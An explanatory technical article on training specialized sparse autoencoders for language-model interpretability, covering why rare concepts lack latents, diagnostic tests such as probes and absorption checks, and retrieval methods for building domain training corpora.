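# Specialized sparse dictionaries for narrow domains and rare concepts

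## What a sparse dictionary is and why rare concepts drop out of it

A sparse dictionary, also called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small neural network trained on the internal state of a larger one. It takes the numbers that a language model computes while reading a text and rewrites them as a sum of a few components chosen from thousands or millions. Many components correspond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a chemical element or a bug in code. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use these dictionaries to see which concepts a model represents. They also strengthen or suppress single components to see how the model's behaviour changes.

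Researchers train most dictionaries on broad web text. A concept that rarely occurs there tends to get no component of its own, even if the model can answer questions about it. These gaps make it harder to study how a model handles subjects such as virology or superconductors. One remedy is a specialized dictionary, which is trained, fine-tuned or extended on text from a single domain. Much of the reason rare concepts go missing lies in the training objective.

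### Activations and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called the activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the activation has 2,304 entries. Individual entries are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things.

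Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction, and the model adds a multiple of that direction to the activation when the concept is present. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model deals with more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that the model fits in more concepts by using directions that are almost perpendicular. Each concept that is present then slightly disturbs the reading of the others, which researchers call interference, but the effect is small as long as few concepts are present at once. Neither hypothesis is certain, and some concepts seem to occupy a circle or a curved surface instead of a single direction.

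### The autoencoder and its loss

Call the activation x. The dictionary's encoder turns it into a much longer list of numbers z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training sets the matrices W and D and the vectors b and c. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, the learned unit of the dictionary. Its row of W and its entry in b determine when the latent fires and how strongly, and its column of D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

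The training objective is

Loss = mean over tokens of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ ).

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, adds λ for every unit of firing strength. Without it, a dictionary with more latents than the activation has entries could copy the activation by using many latents at once, and the latents would explain nothing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, also multiplies each zᵢ in the penalty by the length of the latent's decoder direction. Otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the firing strengths tiny and the directions long. The derivation below prevents this by giving every direction length one.

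Designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The ReLU dictionary uses the L1 penalty, which also shrinks all firing strengths towards zero. A TopK dictionary drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each token. A JumpReLU dictionary learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets its output to zero below that threshold.

Three measures recur in the literature. The sparsity measure, L0, is the average number of latents active per token:

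L0 = mean over tokens of the number of latents with zᵢ > 0.

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation x̄:

Explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²).

Patched loss measures what the reconstruction is worth to the language model itself. The experimenter replaces x by x̂ at the chosen layer, lets the model finish its computation, and records its error in predicting the next token:

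Patched loss = − mean over tokens of log P(next token, given x̂ in place of x).

Many papers convert this into a share, called loss recovered, with the unmodified model at one end and a model whose activation the experimenter has set to zero at the other:

Loss recovered = (L_zero − L_patched) / (L_zero − L_clean).

This share makes reconstructions look better than they are, because zeroing the activation damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 and got 98.2% on this scale. Yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

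All of these measures are averages over tokens, so they barely change when a dictionary misses a concept that occurs on one token in ten million.

### The frequency argument

Suppose a concept has its own direction, occurs on a fraction p of tokens, and adds strength a to the activation whenever it occurs. Suppose too that no other concept overlaps with its direction. If no latent covers the concept, the dictionary leaves an error of a² on each of those tokens. If a latent covers it and fires with strength z, the cost on such a token is

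(a − z)² + λz.

This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, where the cost comes to λa − λ²/4. The saving per occurrence is the difference from a²:

a² − λa + λ²/4 = (a − λ/2)².

When a is above λ/2, a latent devoted to the concept lowers the expected loss per token by **p(a − λ/2)²**. For a weaker concept, a latent does not lower the loss, however often the concept appears. A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so the loss is lowest when they go to the concepts with the largest values of p(a − λ/2)².

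If two concepts both have strength a = 1 and the penalty is λ = 0.2, a latent for either one lowers the loss by 0.81 per occurrence. Suppose the names of months occur on one token in a thousand (p = 10⁻³) and the Meissner effect, the expulsion of magnetic fields from a superconductor, occurs on one in ten million (p = 10⁻⁷). A latent for month names then lowers the expected loss by 8.1 × 10⁻⁴, and a latent for the Meissner effect lowers it by 8.1 × 10⁻⁸, ten thousand times less. To close that gap at its original frequency, the Meissner effect would have to be about 90 times as strong. If the dictionary is instead trained on physics text in which the Meissner effect occurs on one token in ten thousand, the reduction rises a thousandfold to 8.1 × 10⁻⁵, although the language model and its direction for the concept have not changed. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

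Changing the sparsity rule does not remove the factor p. With a fixed penalty λ per active latent, the reduction in loss is p(a² − λ). Under TopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing each one, the reduction is at most pa². A training objective can also affect this product without changing the training text by giving more weight to badly reconstructed examples, as the tilted loss does.

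A dictionary is also more likely to miss rare concepts because its training data contains few examples of them. A training run of 500 million tokens contains about 50 occurrences of a concept that appears once per 10 million tokens, and 500,000 of one that appears once per thousand. Ten million tokens of the physics text would contain a thousand occurrences of the Meissner effect, as many as ten billion tokens of the general text.

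Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive the same ordering in a more general form. They write the expected loss as a sum over concepts, where each term is the concept's frequency times a loss that depends on how many latents represent it. If every concept is a single direction of equal strength, a dictionary of N latents learns the N most frequent concepts. If frequencies also follow a power law, the loss falls as a power of N, as it does in practice.

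The argument assumes no interference, and Michaud and colleagues say that real activations violate their version of this assumption. First, a rare concept's direction may overlap with a common one. If the Meissner direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction of an existing latent for magnetism, that latent can already reduce the loss by (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25 per occurrence, so a latent devoted to the Meissner effect reduces it by only a further 0.56 instead of 0.81. Second, the rare concept's latent may misfire. If interference sets off the Meissner latent on one token in a million, it fires wrongly ten times for each correct firing. A misfire at full strength adds 0.99 to the loss (0.81 of error and 0.18 of penalty), while a correct firing reduces it by 0.81. Both effects leave rare concepts worse off than the simple product suggests.

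Work with synthetic data supports the general concern about overlap. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions and trains dictionaries of 4,096 latents on them. When a dictionary has fewer latents than there are true directions, training favors blending several directions into one latent. When concepts co-occurred more strongly, explained variance rose, but the latents became slightly worse detectors of the true concepts. However, the rarest concept in the standard setting has a base frequency of one in two thousand samples, so the benchmark leaves out the much rarer concepts in the tail. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows theoretically that dictionaries shrink concepts whose directions overlap with many others, and sometimes lose them altogether.

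### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

The best-known evidence from a real model comes from three dictionaries, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, that Templeton and colleagues trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether a dictionary covered a concept, they gave the model a phrase naming the concept and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activate it, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

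Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. In the 34-million-latent dictionary, however, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model evidently has information about boroughs for which the dictionary has no latent.

They then tested what decides whether a concept gets a latent, using 100 to 200 single-word concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A concept's frequency in the training text predicted well whether it had a latent, and the curves for the four categories were similar. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The table shows the arithmetic.

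| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents | One divided by live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, the Meissner effect in the example, at one token in ten million, would be borderline for the largest dictionary and probably missing from the other two. Academic groups commonly use dictionaries of about 70,000 to 130,000 latents, for which it would be about a hundred times too rare. Even the count of live latents is unreliable for concepts this rare. A perfect latent for such a concept would not activate in a ten-million-token sample about 37% of the time, and the researchers would record it as dead.

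Templeton and colleagues counted frequency by searching for the bare word, which is misleading for an element such as lead, whose name has other meanings. Their dictionary data closely resembled Claude 3 Sonnet's training text, so they could not tell whether a concept's frequency matters because of the dictionary's training or the model's. The difference is important for specialized dictionaries, because new text can help only with concepts that the model already represents. The model demonstrably represents the boroughs, which is reassuring, but they are only one case.

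A reconstruction can also keep a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", firing together, would pick out New York City. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) proves a bound on how many concepts a dictionary can separate when each may use several latents. With a million latents and at most two per concept, the bound is about 500 billion, though according to the paper, counting combinations does not guarantee that each marks out a distinct set of activations. A separate test for linear structure in the dictionary's error can help determine whether the error still contains the concept in readable form. A diffuse combination is a poor substitute for a single latent when a researcher wants to find a concept by looking through latents, or to switch it off.

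### What more width buys

Training a larger dictionary can recover some concepts that a smaller one misses. Templeton and colleagues report a group of earthquake latents in their dictionaries of 4 million and 34 million latents that has no counterpart in their smallest one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of size on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction quality. Some latents improved it because they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed, while others worsened it because they duplicated information it already had.

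Part of a larger dictionary's added width goes to splitting common concepts into finer ones. One San Francisco latent in Anthropic's smallest dictionary becomes two in the next and eleven in the largest. The sparsity penalty also favors merging concepts, because a single latent for "blue square" incurs a smaller penalty than one for "blue" and one for "square" firing together. Leask and colleagues found that a latent for Einstein decomposes into directions for scientist, Germany and famous person, among others.

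Michaud and colleagues examine how severe this problem could become. If a common concept fills a curved surface, a dictionary can keep lowering its loss by tiling that surface with more latents instead of learning rare concepts. In one simulation with a single such concept, a dictionary with 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts. They do not claim that real dictionaries behave this way. When they let the strength of the simulated concept vary, as it seems to in real models, the tiling stopped after about two latents per dimension. They regard this as the best argument against the pessimistic case.

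Rare concepts can drop out even when a dictionary has enough latents for every concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. When the directions' frequencies ranged from about 6 in 100 to 3 in a million, all four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three, including JumpReLU, only 7–9%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most frequent. The results for the three weaker designs are weak evidence about frequency, since those designs also failed when all directions were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions at equal frequencies, so its drop to 43% is attributable to the spread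 in frequency. The exact percentages should not be carried over to language models, because packing 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions makes them overlap severely.

Templeton and colleagues extrapolate from their rule to estimate that a dictionary needs on the order of a billion live latents to include a concept seen once in a billion tokens. That is about eighty times as many as their largest dictionary had. If a latent needs a fixed number of examples to form, the training data must grow in proportion. They judge that extracting all of the model's features would take far more compute than training the model did.

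One objection is that the tail must end somewhere, because a model has finitely many parameters and every concept uses some of them. Readers discussing an online post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried to estimate how many latents this would allow. They guessed that Claude 3 Sonnet resembles a model with 70 billion parameters and activations of about 8,200 entries. Dividing the parameter count by the activation size gives 8.5 million latents, squaring the activation size gives 67 million, and a guess at the amount of memorized information gives 500 million. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so these estimates are themselves based on a guess, but all of them are below a billion. The lowest is hard to reconcile with the results for the boroughs, because a dictionary with 12 million live latents already exceeds that estimate and still lacks about 40% of the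 boroughs. Either the model holds more concepts than the lowest estimate, or many latents duplicate one another, as the splitting of San Francisco would suggest.

If the number of concepts has a ceiling, a complete dictionary would take less compute than Templeton and colleagues feared, but concepts would still enter it in the same order. Training on different text changes that order. Assuming the Meissner effect accounts for one token in ten thousand in physics text, the same rule of thumb implies that a dictionary needs only about ten thousand live latents to include it. This estimate extrapolates from single-word concepts in broad text, and ordinary grammar and vocabulary, which are as common in physics books as elsewhere, would still take up many of the latents.

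## Checking whether the general dictionary misses the domain

A general dictionary can do badly on physics or medical text for several reasons, and training a new one on domain text helps with only some of them. The language model may not represent the concept at the chosen layer. The dictionary may already have a latent for it that is hard to find, or may spread it over several latents. Measurements on the existing model and dictionary can rule these out, and they take far less compute than training a new dictionary.

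### Reconstruction on domain and general text

The quickest check is to run the dictionary on a sample of each kind of text and compare explained variance and patched loss. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) published baselines of this kind in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They trained a dictionary on layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using English educational web pages, then measured it on other text before adapting it. They give no patched loss for six of the languages they tested.

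| Text | Explained variance | L0 | Patched loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English web text | 0.719 | 50 | 2.385 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 56 | 2.464 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 47 | 0.935 |
| Dutch | 0.568 | 48 | – |
| German | 0.559 | 52 | – |
| Italian | 0.543 | 53 | – |
| Portuguese | 0.532 | 54 | – |
| Polish | 0.510 | 52 | – |
| Russian | 0.455 | 57 | 4.716 |
| Japanese | 0.348 | 58 | – |

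On Japanese text, the dictionary reproduces about a third of the variation in the activations, even though more latents fire per token than on general English. Its results on the United Nations debates are almost the same as on general English.

The size of a gap depends on the model and the dictionary as well as the domain. For Llama-3.1-8B, Koriagin and colleagues used a dictionary from the public Llama Scope collection. Its score fell from 0.672 on general text to 0.657 on Russian, a far smaller drop than the Qwen dictionary's. The researchers do not explain the difference, which could come from the dictionaries' training text or the language models.

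Patched loss is harder to compare across texts. The Qwen dictionary explains much less variance on chemistry than on general text, yet its patched loss there is less than half as large, probably because the chemistry text is easier to predict. Koriagin and colleagues do not report the unmodified model's loss, so a reader cannot tell how much of each figure the dictionary causes. A fair comparison uses the added loss on each kind of text:

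Added loss = L_patched − L_clean.

Explained variance can also mislead, because it divides the error by the variation of the activations, which may be smaller on a narrow subject than on the whole web. If the error stays at 0.28 while the variation falls from 1 to 0.8, explained variance drops from 0.72 to 0.65 although the reconstruction is no worse. The raw errors are therefore worth comparing as well.

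Very large activations have the opposite effect and can hide a gap. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that in some models they put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A dictionary that reproduces this direction scores well even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. The paper reports that explained variance can reach 99.96% while a third of the variance outside that direction remains unexplained. Removing the direction from both the activations and the reconstructions before computing the score avoids the problem.

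Missing a single rare concept barely changes the result of even a careful comparison, because the comparison averages over tokens. A large gap shows that the dictionary fits the domain poorly, but the cause may just as well be unfamiliar grammar or formatting as missing concepts. The remaining checks therefore focus on particular concepts and on the error itself.

### Whether the model represents the concept

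A linear probe is a classifier that reads a single direction of the activation:

P(concept | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + v))).

Training sets the direction w and the offset v from passages that people have labelled as containing the concept or not. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really contain the concept, and recall is the share of passages containing the concept that the probe flags. F1 combines the two:

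F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A latent with a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder is a linear classifier, because it fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold. So it cannot detect the concept better than the best possible linear probe at the same layer. If a well-trained probe fails there, retraining the dictionary at that layer is unlikely to help, however much domain text it gets.

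The negative passages for the Meissner effect should discuss other properties of superconductors, because a probe trained against random web pages may only learn to recognize physics. The researcher must also score the probe on passages it has not seen. With 2,304 entries per activation and a few hundred training passages, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random.

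A probe can fail even when the model represents the concept, for example because there are too few examples, the labels are wrong, or the probe is at the wrong layer. A contribution to the online discussion *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* points out that a model could represent a concept with a few linear directions at one layer and not at another. The researcher should therefore repeat the probe at several layers and look for a general dictionary at the layer where the probe works best. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

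Latents usually score below probes even when a dictionary covers the concept. On the synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, probes for the 4,096 most frequent concepts reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best dictionary design peaked at about 0.88. A similar pattern holds in real models. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that dictionaries did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected latents to help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong or test data differed from training data, but found no consistent advantage over simple baselines. A latent that scores 0.1 below the probe is therefore not a sign that the dictionary lacks the concept.

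### Searching the existing latents

The researcher can also use the labelled passages to search the dictionary, by recording each latent's strongest activation in each passage and ranking the latents by F1. With tens of thousands of latents and a few hundred passages, some latent will score well by luck, so the final score should come from passages not used for the ranking.

Comparing each latent's encoder direction with the probe's direction w finds candidate latents faster. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) did this in Gemma 2 2B with probes that recognize the first letter of a word. For each letter, one or at most a couple of latents clearly stood out.

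The result depends on the firing threshold. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent mostly fires on text unrelated to the bridge. From a rough reading of a graph, it estimates that the name fits only the strongest activations, less than 10% of the total. Counting every nonzero activation would make the latent look imprecise, so the search should try several thresholds.

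Sparsity also affects the result. In Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with high L0. The cleanest latents came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in later layers. If a concept seems to be missing at one sparsity level, another public dictionary for the same layer may have it.

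A dictionary may also split the concept between several latents. To check for this, the researcher trains a classifier on the best latent alone, then on the best two, and so on. For the letter L in one dictionary, F1 rose sharply when the second latent was added, because one latent fired on lowercase words and the other on uppercase ones. Chanin and colleagues count a rise of more than 0.03 as a split. A researcher can use such latents together without training a new dictionary.

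### Absorption as a false alarm

Low recall can also result from absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a more general one on some inputs. One Gemma Scope dictionary has a latent that fires on words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with that of the probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of the general latent's cosine. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of the probe's direction. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by switching off the "short" latent, which sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off had no significant effect.

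Their proof explains why training favors this arrangement. Take two perpendicular directions of length one, f₁ for the general concept and f₂ for a specific one that never occurs without it. Let both have strength 1. The parameter δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the specific latent absorbs:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Firing strength when both concepts occur |
|---|---|---|---|
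| General latent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ | 1 − δ |
| Specific latent | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ | 1 |

When both concepts occur, the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂,

which is exact for every δ. If both occur together with probability p₁₂ and the general concept occurs alone with probability p₁, the sparsity penalty is

λ [ p₁₂(2 − δ) + p₁ ].

The penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the general latent no longer fires on the specific cases. The proof leaves out the length of the decoder directions. Even if the penalty includes their length, as in Anthropic's dictionaries, it still falls from 2 to √2 for a token with both concepts.

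In physics, a latent for superconductivity might not activate on the names of particular superconducting materials because each material's latent already includes that direction. If the test passages contained many such names, the superconductivity latent would have low recall and the concept would seem to be missing from the dictionary.

To check for absorption, the researcher takes the passages that the probe classifies correctly and the main latents miss, then switches off the active latents one at a time while the model answers a question that depends on the concept. Chanin and colleagues count a case as absorption when the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 on their scale. Their absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of passages the probe classifies correctly.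 It is probably an underestimate, since it excludes cases where several latents absorb the concept together or the main latent still fires weakly. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested on a language model, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones, so a wider or specialized dictionary with many narrow latents could make it worse. As the proof shows, absorption cannot be detected from reconstruction scores. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), a training method that reduced absorption also lowered explained variance, from 72.2% to 69.5% as masking increased. All of this evidence on absorption rates comes from spelling, so the thresholds may need adjusting for scientific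 concepts.

### Filtering a dictionary down to one domain

The general dictionary may already contain enough latents to survey a whole subject. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, April 2026) presents a method that selects a domain's latents without retraining. The paper applies it to a biology textbook, using Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents each at layers 20 and 21, and uses textbooks on world history and geology for contrast.

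The method drops latents that barely fire on the biology text. It ranks the rest mainly by how much more they fire on biology than on the contrast books, and by how concentrated they are in particular chapters. After removing latents that have no description, or one that only concerns the form of the text, it sends the top 30,000 to an automated judge with their descriptions and example sentences from the biology and contrast books. The judge decides whether the concept is visible in the sentences, whether it belongs to the biology topic, and whether the match is more distinctive than in the contrast text.

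Winnicki and colleagues then linked latents that fire in the same sentences, and 87% of the total link weight joined latents from the same chapter. The filter had already favored latents that concentrate in chapters, which accounts for part of this agreement. They also did not measure what share of the textbook's concepts has a latent. A researcher could estimate that share by checking the selected latents against the book's glossary. To cover rare concepts, the researcher would have to lower the initial cutoff, which removes latents that fire at a rate below 5 in 10,000 on the target text.

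### Testing the error for linear structure

The dictionary's reconstruction error may still contain concepts in a form that new latents could capture. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, test for this by predicting the error from the activation with a linear map. For each token, the error is

e(x) = x − x̂.

The researcher fits a matrix B, plus an offset, that minimizes the average of ‖Bx − e(x)‖² on one set of tokens. The score is the share of the error's variation that the map predicts on other tokens, averaged over the entries of the vector:

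R² = 1 − (mean of (e − Bx)²) / (mean of (e − ē)²).

Engels and colleagues fitted the map on 150,000 activations and scored it on 97,000 others, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text because dictionaries reconstruct those more easily. Across dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, R² ranged from 15% to 72%. They also computed what remains unexplained when the map is added to the dictionary:

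Nonlinear error = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx).

A high R² suggests that the dictionary fails to learn whole linear parts of the activation, which may include missing concepts. A low R² means that most of the error is a nonlinear function of the activation, which additional latents are less likely to remove. The best evidence for this interpretation comes from dictionaries of different sizes. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, at a fixed L0, the nonlinear error stayed about constant as the dictionaries grew, so the improvement came from the linear part.

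A more direct test gave a smaller difference. Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The dictionary trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the nonlinear part, and its latents were about five percentage points more interpretable. So even when R² is low, a new dictionary may still learn something from the nonlinear part.

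R² also falls as dictionaries get wider or use more latents per token, so no fixed value counts as high. Specialization looks promising if, with the same dictionary, both the unexplained variance and R² are higher on domain text than on general text. Part of the predictable error may come from reconstructions that are too small. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. If the map only corrected for this, its output would point almost exactly along the activation, but the measured cosine was about 0.5. The section on medicine covers the analysis of unexplained error for medical dictionaries in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025).

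R² is again an average, so it can hide a single rare concept. The probe's direction w allows a narrower test. Let x⁺ and x⁻ be the average activations on passages with and without the concept, and x̂⁺ and x̂⁻ the average reconstructions:

Share retained = (w·x̂⁺ − w·x̂⁻) / (w·x⁺ − w·x⁻).

A value near 1 means the reconstruction keeps the concept, perhaps through a combination of latents, while a value near 0 means the concept is left in the reconstruction error.

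### Wider or specialized: an invented example

If the existing latents are inadequate, a wider general dictionary may already be public. It needs its own search because it does not simply add latents to the narrower one. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* looked for 22 safety-related latents from Anthropic's smallest dictionary among those published from the largest, and found related ones for only 7. A reader objected that the published list was incomplete, so the true number may be higher. Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries mostly struggle with the same tokens as smaller ones, so a wider dictionary may not help much.

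The following numbers are invented. A researcher wants a latent for the Meissner effect in a model whose general dictionary has 65,000 live latents. Explained variance is 0.72 on general text and 0.66 on physics text. The test set has 200 passages about the effect and 800 about other aspects of superconductivity and magnetism.

| | Passages flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
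| Linear probe | 200 | 190 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Best latent | 120 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The model clearly represents the concept, and the probe outperforms the best latent by far more than usual. Combining the best five latents raises F1 only to 0.45, and the reconstruction retains 20% of the concept's signal. The best latent misses 140 of the passages about the effect, and the probe identifies 132 of them. Absorption accounts for only 8 of these misses. If it had accounted for 100, the researcher could have used the absorbing latents together with the main one, without training anything new.

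A public dictionary with a million live latents exists for the same layer. By the rule of thumb from Anthropic's dictionaries, it should cover concepts that occur about once per million tokens. The Meissner effect occurs only once per ten million tokens in this example, so the dictionary probably misses it. The researcher searches the dictionary and finds a best F1 of 0.41, which confirms the estimate. They then decide to train a specialized dictionary on physics text.

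## Collecting the training text from a small seed set

The researcher in the example now needs far more physics text than the thousand labelled passages, which total 200,000 tokens at 200 tokens each. Those passages should also stay out of training because the researcher will need them to test the new dictionary. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024; published in the Findings of NAACL 2025), Muhamed, Diab and Smith describe how to grow a small sample into a training corpus. They take a seed set of a few thousand tokens, search a large general corpus for similar text, and continue training a general dictionary on what they find.

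The best corpus to search is the language model's own training text, because the model probably represents the concepts that occur there. Google has not published that text for its Gemma models, so Muhamed and colleagues searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

A search cannot add mentions of a concept to the corpus. It can only gather the existing ones into a smaller body of text. Suppose the corpus has N tokens, the concept occurs on a fraction p of them, the researcher keeps M tokens, and these contain a share r of all the occurrences. The concept's new frequency is

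p′ = r p N / M.

OpenWebText has roughly nine billion tokens. If the Meissner effect occurs on one token in ten million, the corpus contains about 900 occurrences. A perfect search that kept 13.9 million tokens would raise the frequency to about one in 15,000, or 650 times higher. If the search found only half of the occurrences, the frequency would be one in 31,000. Keeping more text raises M and usually r, but once the relevant pages run out, every further page dilutes the concept. The three search methods below rank pages differently, so they reach a different r for a given M.

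### Matching words with BM25

BM25 is a standard formula from search engines. It treats the seed set as a query and scores every page d by the words they share:

score(d) = Σ idf(w) · (k + 1) n(w, d) / ( n(w, d) + k (1 − b + b · length(d) / average length) )

The sum runs over the words w of the query, and n(w, d) is the number of times w occurs on page d. The weight idf(w) is roughly the logarithm of the total number of pages divided by the number that contain w. If "superconductor" is on one page in 50,000 and "field" is on one in 20, their weights are about 10.8 and 3.0. The constant k limits the effect of repetition. With k = 1.2 and a page of average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1 and ten occurrences multiply it by 1.96. The multiplier stays below 2.2 however often the word occurs. The constant b reduces the scores of long pages, which would otherwise tend to score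 higher because they contain more words.

The method takes little compute, because the researcher can index the corpus once and look up only the words in the query. But if a page describes how a superconductor expels a magnetic field without using the name Meissner, that query word adds nothing to the page's score. BM25 also gives high weights to words that are rare on the web because they belong to a type of document rather than a topic. If the seed set consists of research papers, the abbreviations in their reference lists count as much as their physics vocabulary.

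### Comparing passages with Contriever

Dense retrieval compares texts by vectors instead of by words. Muhamed and colleagues used Contriever, a neural network that turns a passage into a single vector. Its developers trained it without labels to give similar vectors to extracts from the same document and dissimilar vectors to extracts from different documents. Passages on the same subject therefore tend to get similar vectors even when their wording differs.

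The researcher runs Contriever on the seed set and on every page of the corpus, computes the cosine similarity between the seed and page vectors, and keeps the highest-scoring pages until they reach the desired number of tokens. The corpus vectors can be reused for any later domain. A page about expelled magnetic fields can rank high even if it doesn't contain the word "Meissner". However, the ranking depends on how Contriever represents similarity, which may differ from how the language model under study does.

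### Re-ranking by gradient influence

Neither method takes account of the dictionary, so either may select an excellent physics page that is useless for training because the general dictionary already reconstructs it well. Muhamed and colleagues addressed this by adapting TracIn to dictionaries. TracIn estimates how much a training example influences a model's predictions.

If the researcher takes a small training step of size η on a candidate, the loss on the seed set falls by approximately

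η ∇L(candidate) · ∇L(seed),

where ∇L is the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to every weight of the dictionary. The TracIn score is this dot product without η. A positive score means that training on the candidate should improve the dictionary on the seed set as well.

For the decoder weights D, the score has a simple form. Take one candidate token and one seed token. Let f be the vector of latent activations on the candidate (z in the formulas of the first section) and e = x − x̂ its reconstruction error. Let f′ and e′ be the same quantities for the seed token. The loss on the candidate is

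L = ‖x − Df − c‖² + λ Σ fⱼ.

The penalty does not contain D, so only the squared error contributes to the slope:

∂L/∂Dᵢⱼ = −2 eᵢ fⱼ.

Multiplying the slopes of the two tokens entry by entry and adding them up gives

Σᵢⱼ (−2 eᵢ fⱼ)(−2 e′ᵢ f′ⱼ) = 4 (Σᵢ eᵢ e′ᵢ)(Σⱼ fⱼ f′ⱼ) = **4 (e·e′)(f·f′)**.

The first factor is large when the dictionary makes the same error on both tokens, and the second is large when the same latents fire on both. The score is the product of the two, so a candidate scores high only when both factors are large. The following example uses invented values for a seed token about the Meissner effect.

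| Candidate token | e·e′ | f·f′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a page on magnetic levitation, with a similar error | 6 | 6 | 144 |
| From a physics lecture that the dictionary reconstructs well | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| From a Russian page on the Meissner effect | 8 | 1 | 32 |
| From a page on magnets, with an error in the opposite direction | −2 | 15 | −120 |

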